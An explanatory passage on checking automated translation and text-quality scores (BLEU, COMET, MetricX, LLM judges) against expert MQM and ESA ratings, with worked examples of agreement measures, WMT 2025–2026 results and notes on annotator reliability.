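# Checking automated quality scores for translation and generated text against expert judgement

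## What automated quality scores are and what they are checked against

An automated quality score is a computer program's numerical estimate of how good a text is. Most of the research on such scores concerns machine translation, though developers now use the same techniques on summaries, chatbot answers and other machine-written prose. The score is a substitute for the rating of an expert, usually a professional translator, who would read the text and find its mistakes. To check a score, researchers collect expert ratings for a sample of texts and compare them with the scores the program gives. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) does this publicly. Human annotators rate the output of competing translation systems, and the organisers test how closely dozens of automated scores match the ratings.

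Experts are slow and expensive, which is the main reason to want a substitute. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) timed annotators on English-to-German translations. A typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment (a sentence or short paragraph) with a light method of marking errors and 49 seconds with a fuller one. At those speeds, 10,000 segments take about 94 hours of uninterrupted work with the light method and 136 with the fuller one. The specialists who used the fuller method were also paid twice as much per hour. A program can score far more text. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) used a commercial language model to score all the official test data of WMT's 2026 contest, which took 68.2 million input tokens and 10.7 million output tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one).

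People use these scores to make several kinds of decisions. A buyer comparing two translation engines wants to know which produces better output overall. A translation agency needs to know which segments it can deliver unedited and which a translator must fix first. Someone running a live service wants to notice if average quality drops from one month to the next. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (Garland and Berger, 2026) adds the cleaning of training data, where scores determine which translated sentences are used to train a new model.

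### How a program arrives at its number

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that will serve for most of what follows. A machine translated the Italian "Non parliamo italiano" as "I don't speak Spanish!" A correct translation would be "We don't speak Italian."

The oldest scores measure how much the output overlaps with a reference, a translation written by a human. BLEU calculates what share of the words and short word sequences in the machine's output also occur in the reference, and adds a penalty if the output is too short. If punctuation marks count as words, two of the five single words match here ("don't" and "speak"), one of the four word pairs matches, and none of the longer sequences match. chrF does much the same with sequences of characters, so a wrong ending on the right word lowers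 the score less. It also gives a little credit for the letters "an" in both "Spanish" and "Italian". Neither score takes meaning into account. "We do not speak Italian." is a good translation, but only four of its six words would match under BLEU.

BERTScore is designed to avoid this problem by using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to each word according to its meaning in context. The program pairs each word of the translation with the reference word whose embedding is most similar, then combines the similarities into one score. A synonym gets nearly full credit, but so, probably, does the most serious error in this sentence, "Spanish" for "Italian", because the two words appear in much the same contexts.

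Trained metrics are fitted to past human ratings. The widely used COMET-22 turns the source, the translation and the reference into embeddings and predicts from them the rating a human would give. Its developers fitted it mainly to ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues built MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by fine-tuning Gemma 3, a general language model with public weights, on WMT ratings. They trained it first on ratings from 0 to 100, then on a mixture of those and error-based scores. When a trained metric is applied to new material, its scores still reflect the scale and the kinds of text in the ratings it was trained on.

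An LLM judge needs no such fitting. Someone prompts a large language model to rate the translation, and the model's reply is the score. The 2025 version of GEMBA, the best-known prompt of this kind, ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Prompts differ in how much output they request. For *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger settled on a prompt that requests only a rating for each segment, with no list of errors or justification. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues have small open models return a score, marked errors, suggested corrections and a fully corrected translation in a single pass. The baselines that WMT (2026) planned for its latest contest still include older metrics (BLEU, BERTScore and COMET-22) alongside Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

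Metrics also differ in whether they need a human translation to compare with. BLEU, chrF and BERTScore do, so they are called reference-based. Quality estimation uses only the source text and the machine translation. Trained metrics and LLM judges come in both forms; CometKiwi, for instance, is a relative of COMET that needs no reference. A live service can only use quality estimation, because nobody pays for both a human and a machine translation of the same text.

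Scores agree less with expert judgement when they are computed without a reference translation. Lavie and colleagues measured how often a score puts rival translations of the same segment in the expert's order, and found 0.539 for COMET-22, which uses references, and 0.484 for CometKiwi, which does not. TASER, an LLM judge that its developers entered in both forms, got 0.549 with references and 0.499 without. Professional translators wrote those references from scratch. For 2026, WMT replaced them with corrected machine output and synthetic references (WMT, 2026), so a reference-based score now partly measures resemblance to machine output.

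### What the experts do

Translation research relies mostly on two procedures for expert judgement. The first, MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), began as a general catalogue of translation errors. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reduced it to the version that WMT has since used in outline. A professional translator reads each segment with the whole document in view, highlights the errors, and gives each one a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale) and a severity. A major error is an actual mistake of meaning or grammar, and a minor error is a small imperfection. A neutral mark records a personal preference and carries no penalty. Each major error adds 5 penalty points, each minor error adds 1, and a minor punctuation error adds only 0.1.

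Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by experiment. They fixed minor errors at 1, tried weights between 1 and 10 for major errors, and resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of translation systems remained. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the power to tell systems apart. Minor punctuation errors got 0.1 because they rarely change the meaning and software can easily repair them, but a missing comma that does change the meaning, as when "Let's eat, grandma" loses its comma, still gets the full 5. They chose these weights to rank systems, and the procedure does not set the number of points at which a text stops being acceptable.

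Error Span Annotation (ESA) is the lighter method that Kocmi and colleagues timed. The annotator highlights errors as minor or major, without classifying them by type, and then scores the whole segment from 0 to 100. The annotator chooses this score directly and doesn't calculate it from the marks. Marking every error first is meant to make annotators rate more carefully than they would from a general impression. For its 2025 contest, WMT told annotators to read 0 as "broken", 33 as "flawed", 66 as "good" and 100 as "perfect".

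An MQM annotator scoring "I don't speak Spanish!" would surely mark "Spanish" as a major accuracy error, for 5 points. "I" in place of "we" could count as a minor error, for 1 point, and the exclamation mark is a minor punctuation error, for 0.1, making 6.1 penalty points in total. A stricter annotator might also mark the wrong pronoun as major, since it changes who the sentence is about, bringing the total to 10.1. An ESA annotator would highlight the same three places and then choose a score. The sentence still conveys that somebody doesn't speak some language, which is more than nothing but less than "flawed" suggests, and Lavie and colleagues give it 25 in their illustration.

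The two results can differ in either direction. In one segment that Kocmi and colleagues print, the German verb chosen for "entered" means typing something in, and because the mistake also affects the auxiliary verb, the annotator marked it twice. An MQM sum would count both marks, but the annotator's own score was a fairly mild 70. Penalty totals also grow with length. Repeating a text that has two major errors raises the total from 10 to 20, though the quality is the same. Freitag and colleagues limited this by allowing at most five errors per segment. WMT (2025), which writes the points as negative numbers, set no floor for them but gave an untranslated segment a fixed score of −25. A segment with six major errors gets −30, so it scores lower than an untranslated one.

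ESA has already changed once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) show annotators several translations of the same document side by side and allow scores only in steps of 5. They also describe the score bands in words. A score of 85 or more means the text needs little or no proofreading, 65 to 80 means it needs light proofreading, and 45 to 60 means it is usable only after substantial revision. Annotators took 53.7 seconds per segment with three translations on screen, compared with 77.8 when they saw one at a time. WMT adopted the method for 2026. Anyone who compares ESA scores across years should check which descriptions the annotators saw.

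### Segment, document and system level

Both procedures give a number to each segment, the smallest piece of text that gets its own score. According to WMT, its segments were single sentences up to 2024 and are now passages of several sentences. A document is the sequence of segments that makes up one text. A system-level score describes a translation system's output overall and is normally the plain mean of its segment scores. BLEU is an exception because it pools its counts over the whole test set before computing a score.

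Whether evaluators judge segments or documents seems to matter little for ranking systems. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared the rankings of ten systems under each method and found a correlation of 0.895, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

A metric's rank can differ between system level and segment level. GPT-4.1, which Lavie and colleagues prompted as a plain LLM judge, came first at system level in 2025 but eighteenth at segment level. YiSi-1, an embedding-similarity metric from 2019, came fourth at system level and first at segment level. Averaging probably explains the LLM's result, because a judge that errs at random on single passages can still get the mean over hundreds of them about right. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review that also covers generated text other than translation, reports that metrics in general tend to do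 better on systems than on sentences.

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) argues that a metric may follow human ratings well across segments and still rank the systems wrongly, because the relation between its scores and human scores varies from system to system. Some systems cause this variation by design, because they generate many candidate translations and submit the one that an automated score rates highest. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that a ranking by automated scores may favour these systems. When Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level comparison on a selected set of systems to examine this effect, COMET-22's agreement with the human ranking rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed.

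### Four things a score can get right

An automated score may rank texts in the right order, rate each text on the expert's scale so that an 80 from the program means the same as an 80 from the expert, lead to the same accept or reject decisions, or give the right average over many texts. A score that does one of these may fail at another, as an invented example shows. An expert scores five texts from 0 to 100 and accepts any that score 85 or above. Programs A to D score the same texts with the same pass mark.

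| | Expert | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 90 | 99 | 70 | 88 | 84 |
| Text 2 | 80 | 97 | 70 | 20 | 86 |
| Text 3 | 70 | 95 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
| Text 4 | 60 | 93 | 70 | 30 | 60 |
| Text 5 | 50 | 91 | 70 | 45 | 50 |
| Average | 70 | 95 | 70 | 44.6 | 70 |
| Pairs in the expert's order | – | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Texts accepted | Text 1 | all five | none | Text 1 | Text 2 |

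Program A ranks the texts in exactly the right order, so it would work well for picking the better of two translations, but its scores are 25 points too high and it accepts every text. Program B gives every text a 70, so its average is exactly right, but it is otherwise useless. Program C agrees with the expert on every accept or reject decision, although its average is far too low and it ranks the four rejected texts in almost the reverse order. Program D's scores are never more than 6 points off, so most people would choose it on sight, but it would reject the only text the expert accepts and accept one that the expert rejects.

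Published contests mostly test whether scoring programs rank outputs in the right order. The two main measures that Lavie and colleagues used depend only on rankings, so they did not convert the programs' scores to a common scale. A program can therefore win such a contest even if its scores cannot be read as levels of quality. WMT first made the accept or reject decision a separate task in 2026, when it asked programs to label each segment as error-free or not (WMT 2026).

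How well a program makes that decision also depends on what it is judging. Garland and Berger's *ROC Analysis* paper measured how well MetricX-23-QE, a trained metric that doesn't use reference translations, separated Chinese-to-English segments with errors from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.813 on the output of the system that came last in the 2023 contest and 0.721 on the output of the winner. Better translations have fewer and subtler errors. These scores rate the metric, so a buyer who used them to compare the translation systems would choose the worse one.

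Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) point out in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* that the mean of a very large number of machine scores barely changes from one sample to the next, which makes it look trustworthy. But if the scoring program is biased, the mean will be wrong, and scoring another 100,000 texts will not correct it. A metric that agrees poorly with experts can still be useful. Even one whose scores tend to fall when the experts' scores rise can reduce the number of expert ratings needed to compare two systems accurately, if it is combined with a few of those ratings in the right way.

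## Choosing a measure of agreement

Checking a score produces two columns of numbers, one from the expert and one from the program, which the checker must reduce to a single figure. Several formulas do this, and they can give very different results for the same columns. Five invented texts are enough to show this. In this example, Metric B is the expert's score minus 20.

| | Expert | Metric A | Metric B |
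|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| Text 2 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| Text 3 | 85 | 90 | 65 |
| Text 4 | 80 | 95 | 60 |
| Text 5 | 40 | 20 | 20 |

Metric A ranks the four good texts in exactly the reverse of the expert's order. It seems decent because it gives the one terrible text a terrible score and the good texts high scores.

### Correlation

Pearson's correlation, r, is the most familiar measure. If x stands for the expert's scores, y for the program's, and a bar for an average, the formula is

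r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and −1 when they lie on a falling one. Adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves r unchanged. Metric B therefore gets 1.0 even though its scores are 20 points too low, while Metric A gets 0.90.

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r calculated on ranks. If no two scores are equal, and d is the difference between a text's two ranks among n texts, then

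ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so a text that is one point worse than its neighbour counts the same as one that is 60 points worse. Metric A's rank differences are 3, 1, 1, 3 and 0, which gives a ρ of exactly 0.

Kendall's τ takes the texts two at a time. With C for the pairs that expert and program put in the same order and D for the pairs they put in opposite orders,

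τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Metric A agrees with the expert on the four pairs that include Text 5 and disagrees on the other six, so τ is −0.2.

All three measures test whether a score ranks texts correctly. Pearson's r also depends on the spacing between the scores. None of them tests whether the scores match the experts' scale, accept or reject decisions, or average.

Metric A's r of 0.90 comes almost entirely from Text 5, which contributes 2,052 of the 2,440 in the numerator of r. Without Text 5, r falls to −1. The same thing happens if the five rows are translation systems and the numbers are their average scores. One system that produces gibberish can push r close to 1 for any metric that recognises gibberish, even if the metric ranks the four good systems badly, and a buyer wants to know which of those four is best. Mathur and colleagues raised this problem in 2020, and Lavie and colleagues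 cite them when explaining why they prefer ranking-based measures to Pearson's. It is a good idea to compute r with and without the worst system or text, and to look at a plot.

An outlier isn't always a nuisance, though. Somebody who only needs to catch disasters would be well served by Metric A.

### Counting pairs

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the program puts in the expert's order. If there are no ties it equals (τ + 1)/2, so Metric A gets 0.40. Ties need a rule, because experts often give two good translations the same score. The segment-level measure that Lavie and colleagues used in 2025 treats a tie as a third possible answer:

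accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs that both tie) / all pairs

A metric with scores like 0.8312 almost never gives two translations the same score, so it would be marked wrong on almost every pair that the expert tied. Tie calibration, which Deutsch and colleagues introduced in 2023, counts any score difference below a tolerance as a tie. Each metric has its own tolerance, chosen to maximise its accuracy. Lavie and colleagues also compared only translations of the same source segment. Otherwise a metric could do well just by giving lower scores to passages that are hard to translate.

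Soft pairwise accuracy (SPA) is for comparing whole translation systems. Ordinary pairwise accuracy treats a near tie and a landslide alike. SPA replaces each verdict with a p-value, obtained by resampling segments, which stands for how sure the scores make us that one system beats the other. With one p-value from the expert's scores and one from the program's,

SPA = average over system pairs of (1 − |p_expert − p_program|)

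Suppose the experts' scores give 0.45 for a pair of systems and the program's give 0.55. The two sets of scores favour different systems, so ordinary accuracy gives 0 for the pair, but both preferences are weak and SPA gives 0.90. If the experts' scores give 0.01 and the program's 0.99, SPA gives 0.02. SPA tests the order of systems, so it does not penalise a program for scoring all of them 20 points too low.

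For 2026, WMT changed its segment-level measure to Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), from DiIanni and Deutsch's *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025). PDP takes the difference in score between every pair of translations of the same source and calculates Pearson's r on those differences. A pair that the expert rates 95 and 40 therefore counts for far more than a pair rated 90 and 85. If the five texts above were translations of one passage, PDP would equal the ordinary r, so Metric A would score 0.90 under the 2026 measure and 0.40 under the 2025 one.

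### Agreement on the scale and on decisions

Krippendorff's alpha tests whether two raters use the scale in the same way. It compares two kinds of disagreement:

α = 1 − D_observed / D_expected

For numerical ratings, D_observed is the average squared difference between the two ratings of the same text. D_expected is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the pool, whichever text they belong to. Metric B is always 20 points off, so its D_observed is 400. Its D_expected is 1,080, so its α is 0.63, which is poor even though its correlation is perfect.

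Metric A's α is 0.86, which most researchers would accept as good agreement (a common threshold is 0.80). Text 5 again causes the high value, this time because its two ratings are both very low, which makes the expected disagreement large. Without Text 5, Metric A's α is −0.75, so its scores are further from the expert's, on average, than two ratings drawn at random from the pool are from each other.

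Cohen's kappa tests accept or reject decisions. With p_o for the share of texts on which the two raters agree and p_e for the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one accepts,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

At a pass mark of 85, the expert accepts Texts 1 to 3 and Metric A accepts Texts 2 to 4. They agree on three of the five texts, or 0.60, but chance alone would give 0.52, so κ is only 0.17. Metric B accepts nothing, so its κ is 0, but lowering its pass mark to 65 would raise κ to 1. The correction for chance matters most when nearly everything is acceptable. If an expert accepts 90 segments out of 100, a program that accepts all 100 agrees with the expert 90% of the time but has a κ of 0. Kappa does not depend on how far a text lies from the pass mark, so accepting a text rated 84 lowers κ as much as accepting one rated 10.

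WMT (2026) uses the Matthews correlation coefficient for its new task of detecting error-free segments. This coefficient is closely related to κ and equals it whenever both raters accept the same number of texts. Both measures depend on the pass mark as well as the score. Garland and Berger show two scoring systems that separate good from bad segments about equally well overall, but whose Matthews coefficients change quite differently as the pass mark moves.

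F1 is another common measure for decisions. Precision is the share of the program's alarms that are right, recall is the share of real cases that it finds, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 does not correct for chance. Lavie and colleagues used it to test whether metrics could identify catastrophic translations, meaning those that an expert rated below 10 out of 100. They set each metric's pass mark to maximize its F1. For English into Egyptian Arabic, almost every metric reached between 76% and 84%, but a metric that reads only the source text, not the translation, also reached 76%. Flagging every translation would score 76% if about 61% of them were catastrophic, and many probably were, because several systems had written standard Arabic where the task asked for Egyptian. For English into Serbian, the source-only metric scored 8% and chrF 17%, while Claude 4 scored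 73% and a second human annotator 86%.

The results for the five texts are as follows.

| Measure | Metric A | Metric B | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson's r | 0.90 | 1.00 | Order and spacing |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.00 | 1.00 | Order |
| Kendall's τ | −0.20 | 1.00 | Order |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.40 | 1.00 | Order |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.86 | 0.63 | The expert's scale |
| Cohen's κ, pass mark 85 | 0.17 | 0.00 | Accept or reject |
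| Program's average minus expert's | −4 | −20 | Average quality |

None of the agreement measures compares the averages, so the last row subtracts one average from the other. No value of any of these measures is good everywhere. In *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) found agreement of 0.78 to 0.83 for metrics on chemistry texts, a domain new to the metrics, where human annotators reached 0.96 with each other.

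### Agreement on marked errors

Some programs mark errors in the text, as MQM and ESA annotators do, and F1 is the usual way to compare a program's marks with an expert's. Calculating F1 requires deciding when two marks count as the same. For example, in "I don't speak Spanish!", the earlier mistranslation of "We don't speak Italian.", an expert marks "I", "Spanish" and the exclamation mark as separate errors, while a program marks "Spanish!" as a single error.

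| Rule for a match | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks must be identical | 0 of 1 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Any overlap is enough | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Overlap earns partial credit, errors count equally | 7/8 | 1/3 | 0.48 |
| Count characters | 8 of 8 | 8 of 9 | 0.94 |

The last rule is roughly what WMT used in 2025, apart from its half credit for a wrong severity. Under that rule, the program loses almost nothing for failing to mark the wrong pronoun, because "I" is only one character long. Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) object to the rule for this reason in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. An MQM or ESA mark stands for one error regardless of its length.

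They tested the rules by degrading the output of four LLM judges in ways that ought to lower the score. When they lengthened every mark by a few characters on each side, F1 under the identical-marks rule fell almost to zero. That seems too strict, since human annotators often disagree about where an error begins. Under the any-overlap rule F1 went up, so a program could score well by marking half the sentence. The partial-credit rule gave sensible scores.

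Perrella and colleagues then deleted some of the judges' marks at random. As more marks were deleted, the scores fell with micro-averaging, which pools the errors of all segments before calculating F1, but rose with macro-averaging, which calculates F1 for each segment and takes the mean. In recent MQM test sets, between 18.9% and 77% of the translated segments contain no errors, and a program that marks nothing in such a segment gets a perfect 1 for it.

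AutoLQA-4.1, one of the 2025 entries, found fewer than 6% of the errors in the MQM portion of that year's data, yet it ranks first of 13 programs under macro-averaging. Under micro-averaging with partial credit, it ranks last, with an F1 of 9.3 out of 100. Qwen3 235B ranks first by that measure, but its F1 is only 22.4. Perrella and colleagues recommend micro-averaging with partial credit. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) also warns about macro-averaging, and separately reports the share of severe errors each program catches, which is probably the most useful number for anyone who publishes translations unedited.

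Agreement on marked errors is a harder test than agreement on scores. A program that gives a harmless word the same penalty as a real mistake it misses can still match the expert's total penalty points. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that experts agree with each other on marked errors significantly more than LLMs agree with them, which may be partly because this test is harder.

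### How stable the figure is

Five texts make ten pairs, so one pair switching between agreement and disagreement changes pairwise accuracy by 0.1. Bootstrapping estimates how much a measure might vary with a different sample. It draws five texts at random from the original five, with replacement, so some texts may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the measure on the new sample. Repeating this at least a thousand times gives a set of results, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of them.

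About a third of the samples for Metric A will lack Text 5, and in those r is −1. In about another 4%, Text 5 appears with only one of the other texts, and r is +1 because two points always lie on a straight line. The 95% interval for Metric A's correlation of 0.90 therefore runs from −1 to 1, the whole possible range.

Larger samples help, though more slowly than one might hope. For well-behaved scores without outliers, a standard approximation by the statistician Ronald Fisher gives these intervals:

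| Measured r | Sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5 systems | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 0.90 | 20 systems | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 100 segments | 0.34 to 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 segments | 0.45 to 0.55 |

Resampling segments shows how the agreement figure would vary with other texts from the same translation systems. A claim that the metric would also rank other systems correctly requires resampling the systems as well. Segments from one document share a subject and a style, so resampling them individually usually makes the confidence interval too narrow, and resampling whole documents is safer. A comparison of two metrics should use the same resampled texts for both and rely on the confidence interval for the difference in their agreement figures.

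Lavie and colleagues compared metrics with a permutation test, using 1,000 resamples. They then went down the list from the best metric and started a new rank whenever a metric was significantly worse than one already in the current rank. They point out that this can put two statistically indistinguishable metrics in different ranks, so a difference of a place or two in the tables below means little.

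If two translation systems differ by 0.87 BLEU points, there is an 80% chance that the difference in BLEU is statistically significant, but it takes a gap of 3.0 points to give the same chance that the experts' scores differ significantly. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the corresponding gaps are 1.5 and 6.1 points. For gaps between these two thresholds, the difference in automated scores will probably be significant, but the difference in the experts' scores may not be.

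### The WMT contests of 2026 and 2025

The most recent large comparison is WMT's 2026 contest, whose organisers published their findings in October. It covered 21 language pairs, and the organisers asked entrants who could not score them all to start with eight, including Czech to German, English to Icelandic and English to Northern Sámi. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints the results for those eight pairs alongside results from the team's own judge, TransRubric.

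| Metric (2026) | Segment level (PDP) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best LLM judges led at both levels without using reference translations. Their lead was wide for segments and narrow for systems, where chrF was 0.034 behind Gemini. One LLM judge, gemba-poly, which ran on the older Llama 3.3 70B, came below chrF at both levels, so Tencent's own table contradicts its conclusion that all the LLM-based evaluators clearly beat the conventional metrics. TransRubric's first place doesn't mean much, because it uses the same Gemini model as the runner-up and the two differ by less than 0.01.

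The 2025 results looked very different for segments. That contest had 16 language pairs, most of them from English, with texts from news, social media, short stories and transcribed speech. Annotators used ESA for 14 pairs and MQM for two. Lavie and colleagues evaluated 48 scoring programs, with SPA for systems and pairwise accuracy with calibrated ties for segments. These are averages over the 14 pairs that had reference translations:

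| Metric (2025) | Segment level (accuracy) | System level (SPA) |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.558 | 0.791 |
| chrF | 0.554 | 0.789 |
| BERTScore | 0.553 | 0.770 |
| TASER, with reference | 0.549 | 0.846 |
| BLEU | 0.543 | 0.770 |
| COMET-22 | 0.539 | 0.709 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 0.533 | 0.811 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.530 | 0.711 |
| Translation-only control | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.489 | 0.849 |
| Claude 4 | 0.352 | 0.833 |
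| Source-only control | 0.193 | 0.509 |

LLM judges led at system level. At segment level, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore scored highest, ahead of every LLM judge and trained metric, which surprised the organisers. Lexical metrics could not be used on the two pairs without references, English to Italian and English to Maasai, and LLM judges led there at both levels (0.764 for GEMBA-v2 at system level and 0.528 for TASER at segment level).

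Lavie and colleagues offer several possible causes. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the segments were whole paragraphs and therefore fewer, and the languages and translation quality varied more than before. When they replaced SPA with ordinary pairwise accuracy, the system-level scores hardly changed, so SPA was not the reason the old metrics did so well at that level.

Another possible explanation was that developers had tuned some translation systems to score well on a metric. Leaving those systems out brought COMET-22 close to chrF, which still scored 0.786. The tuning therefore explains a good part of the trained metrics' weakness at system level, but not the strength of the older metrics.

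Differences in reference quality explain more. In five language pairs the human reference was clearly better than every machine translation, and in three others it ranked around the middle. The system-level agreement of YiSi-1, chrF, BLEU and BERTScore was about 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the second group than in the first, while that of several small LLM judges, which don't use references, was higher by at least as much. The groups contain different languages, so reference quality may not account for the whole change, but a metric that counts matching words depends on the reference it is matching against. The organisers also collected human ratings only for the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF, which may have helped chrF and similar metrics.

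The segment-level measure itself probably accounts for some of the LLM judges' low scores. The source-only control gives every translation of a segment the same score, so it is right only on pairs that the experts tied, and its 0.193 is the share of those pairs. A program that tossed a coin and never tied would be right on half of the other pairs, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 got 0.352, though it surely judges translations better than a coin. A more likely explanation is that LLM judges give a few round numbers, such as 85 and 90, and so tie many pairs that the experts did not. Tie calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but can't break any.

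Under PDP, the 2026 measure, a program's penalty for a tie is small when the expert saw only a small difference. This may be one reason LLM judges rose to the top at segment level. Other possible reasons are better models, different languages, a new annotation method and references that are no longer written from scratch. The two tables alone are not enough to separate these effects.

Cohere's *North Small Translate* (2026) used segment-level pairwise accuracy on 24,000 translated segments in ten languages and found that LLM judges clearly beat older metrics such as xCOMET and spBLEU. It presents this as confirming Lavie and colleagues, but they found that LLM judges were better at the system level and worse at the segment level. Cohere used its own annotations, so its texts and annotators may simply have suited LLM judges better.

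A program can also have a high average despite a specific weakness that the test data seldom reveals. As part of the 2025 contest, a research team submitted GAMBIT+, a set of translation pairs that differ only in the grammatical gender of somebody's occupation. The source texts do not state a gender, so both versions should get the same score. All the programs the team analysed scored the masculine and feminine versions differently, some by less than 4% and one by more than 100%. Another set, CoDrift, contains translations that begin faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high scores.

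### Accuracy against fluency

Every measure so far takes the expert's score as given, but that score combines accuracy (whether the translation has the same meaning as the source) and fluency (whether it reads well). For example, an expert might score three translations of one passage with MQM penalty points, where fewer points are better.

| | Accuracy points | Fluency points | Total | Total with fluency doubled |
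|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation P | 0 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Translation Q | 5 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Translation R | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Suppose one program detects only accuracy errors and produces the ranking P, Q, R, while another detects only fluency errors and produces the ranking R, Q, P. Measured against the expert's ordinary total, the accuracy program orders all three pairs correctly and the fluency program none. If fluency errors count double, the results are reversed, even though the expert has marked the same errors.

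In MQM, the balance between accuracy and fluency is visible. Major errors carry the same penalty in either category, and anyone can recalculate the totals with other weights. An ESA annotator weighs the two privately when choosing a number from 0 to 100, and two annotators may weigh them differently without anyone noticing. The balance also depends on the texts. If all the systems in a test produce fluent text, their scores differ mainly in accuracy, and a program's inability to judge fluency doesn't lower its agreement with the experts.

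In the 2025 results, the translation-only control scored 0.494 at segment level, ahead of GPT-4.1 and well above chance. It uses neither the source nor the reference, so it can't check whether a translation is accurate. It may have picked up more than fluency, such as text in the wrong script. But if a program can partly predict expert scores without seeing the source, agreement with those scores is a weak test of whether it detects mistranslations.

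Some developers now measure accuracy and fluency separately. *Beyond Prompts* ranks translations separately by accuracy, by fluency and by MQM score. Cohere's judge rates fluency and adequacy (its word for accuracy) separately, then averages them with equal weight, which brought it slightly closer to human ratings than a single score did. A publisher of dosage instructions would want accuracy to count for much more. It should fix the weights before comparing metrics, because afterwards it's easy to find weights that favour the metric already in use.

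## Collecting expert judgements and comparing the score with a second expert

The measures of agreement described so far compare a program's scores with an expert's ratings, which are assumed to be correct. But experts overlook errors, disagree with each other and differ in strictness, so low agreement can result from flaws in the program's scores or in the ratings. Careful collection improves the ratings, and having a second expert rate the same texts independently shows how reliable they are.

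### Who annotates, and how long they take

For years WMT got many of its human ratings from researchers and from crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay and are mostly not translators. The switch to professionals goes back to Freitag and colleagues, who collected new ratings for ten translations of each of two WMT test sets from 2020. Crowd workers scored them from 0 to 6, a group of six professional translators used the same scale, and another six professionals marked errors under MQM. Four of the ten English-to-German translations are enough to show the difference:

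| English to German | Crowd, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, penalty points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Worst machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 | 2.99 |

The crowd workers' averages for all ten translations lie within half a point of each other, while the professionals' averages are spread over almost two points. Linguists made the paraphrase by rewriting an existing translation with different words and sentence structures wherever they could. Professionals rated it above every machine translation, but the crowd rated it below the best of these, probably because a literal translation is easier to check.

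WMT's original human ranking agreed little with the professionals' MQM ranking for English to German, and correlated negatively with it for Chinese to English. Most automated metrics matched the MQM ranking better than WMT's human ratings did. Anyone who checks a metric against crowd ratings may therefore reject one that rates translations better than the crowd does.

Professionals also need enough time. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2025) collected new ratings for eight English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 contest, one of them human. They recruited 13 translators with relevant degrees, tested and interviewed them, and put them under no time pressure. These translators used RATE, which grades each error from 1 to 5 and asks for separate accuracy and fluency scores. A second group, made up of native Russian speakers with advanced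 English, used ESA in nearly the same form as WMT. They didn't need a degree or experience in translation.

| | WMT's annotators, ESA | In-house annotators, ESA | Translators, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per segment | 34 seconds | 2 min 28 s | 6 min 19 s |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.65 | 3.34 | 4.66 |
| Quality levels told apart by 0–100 score | 2 | 6 | 7 |

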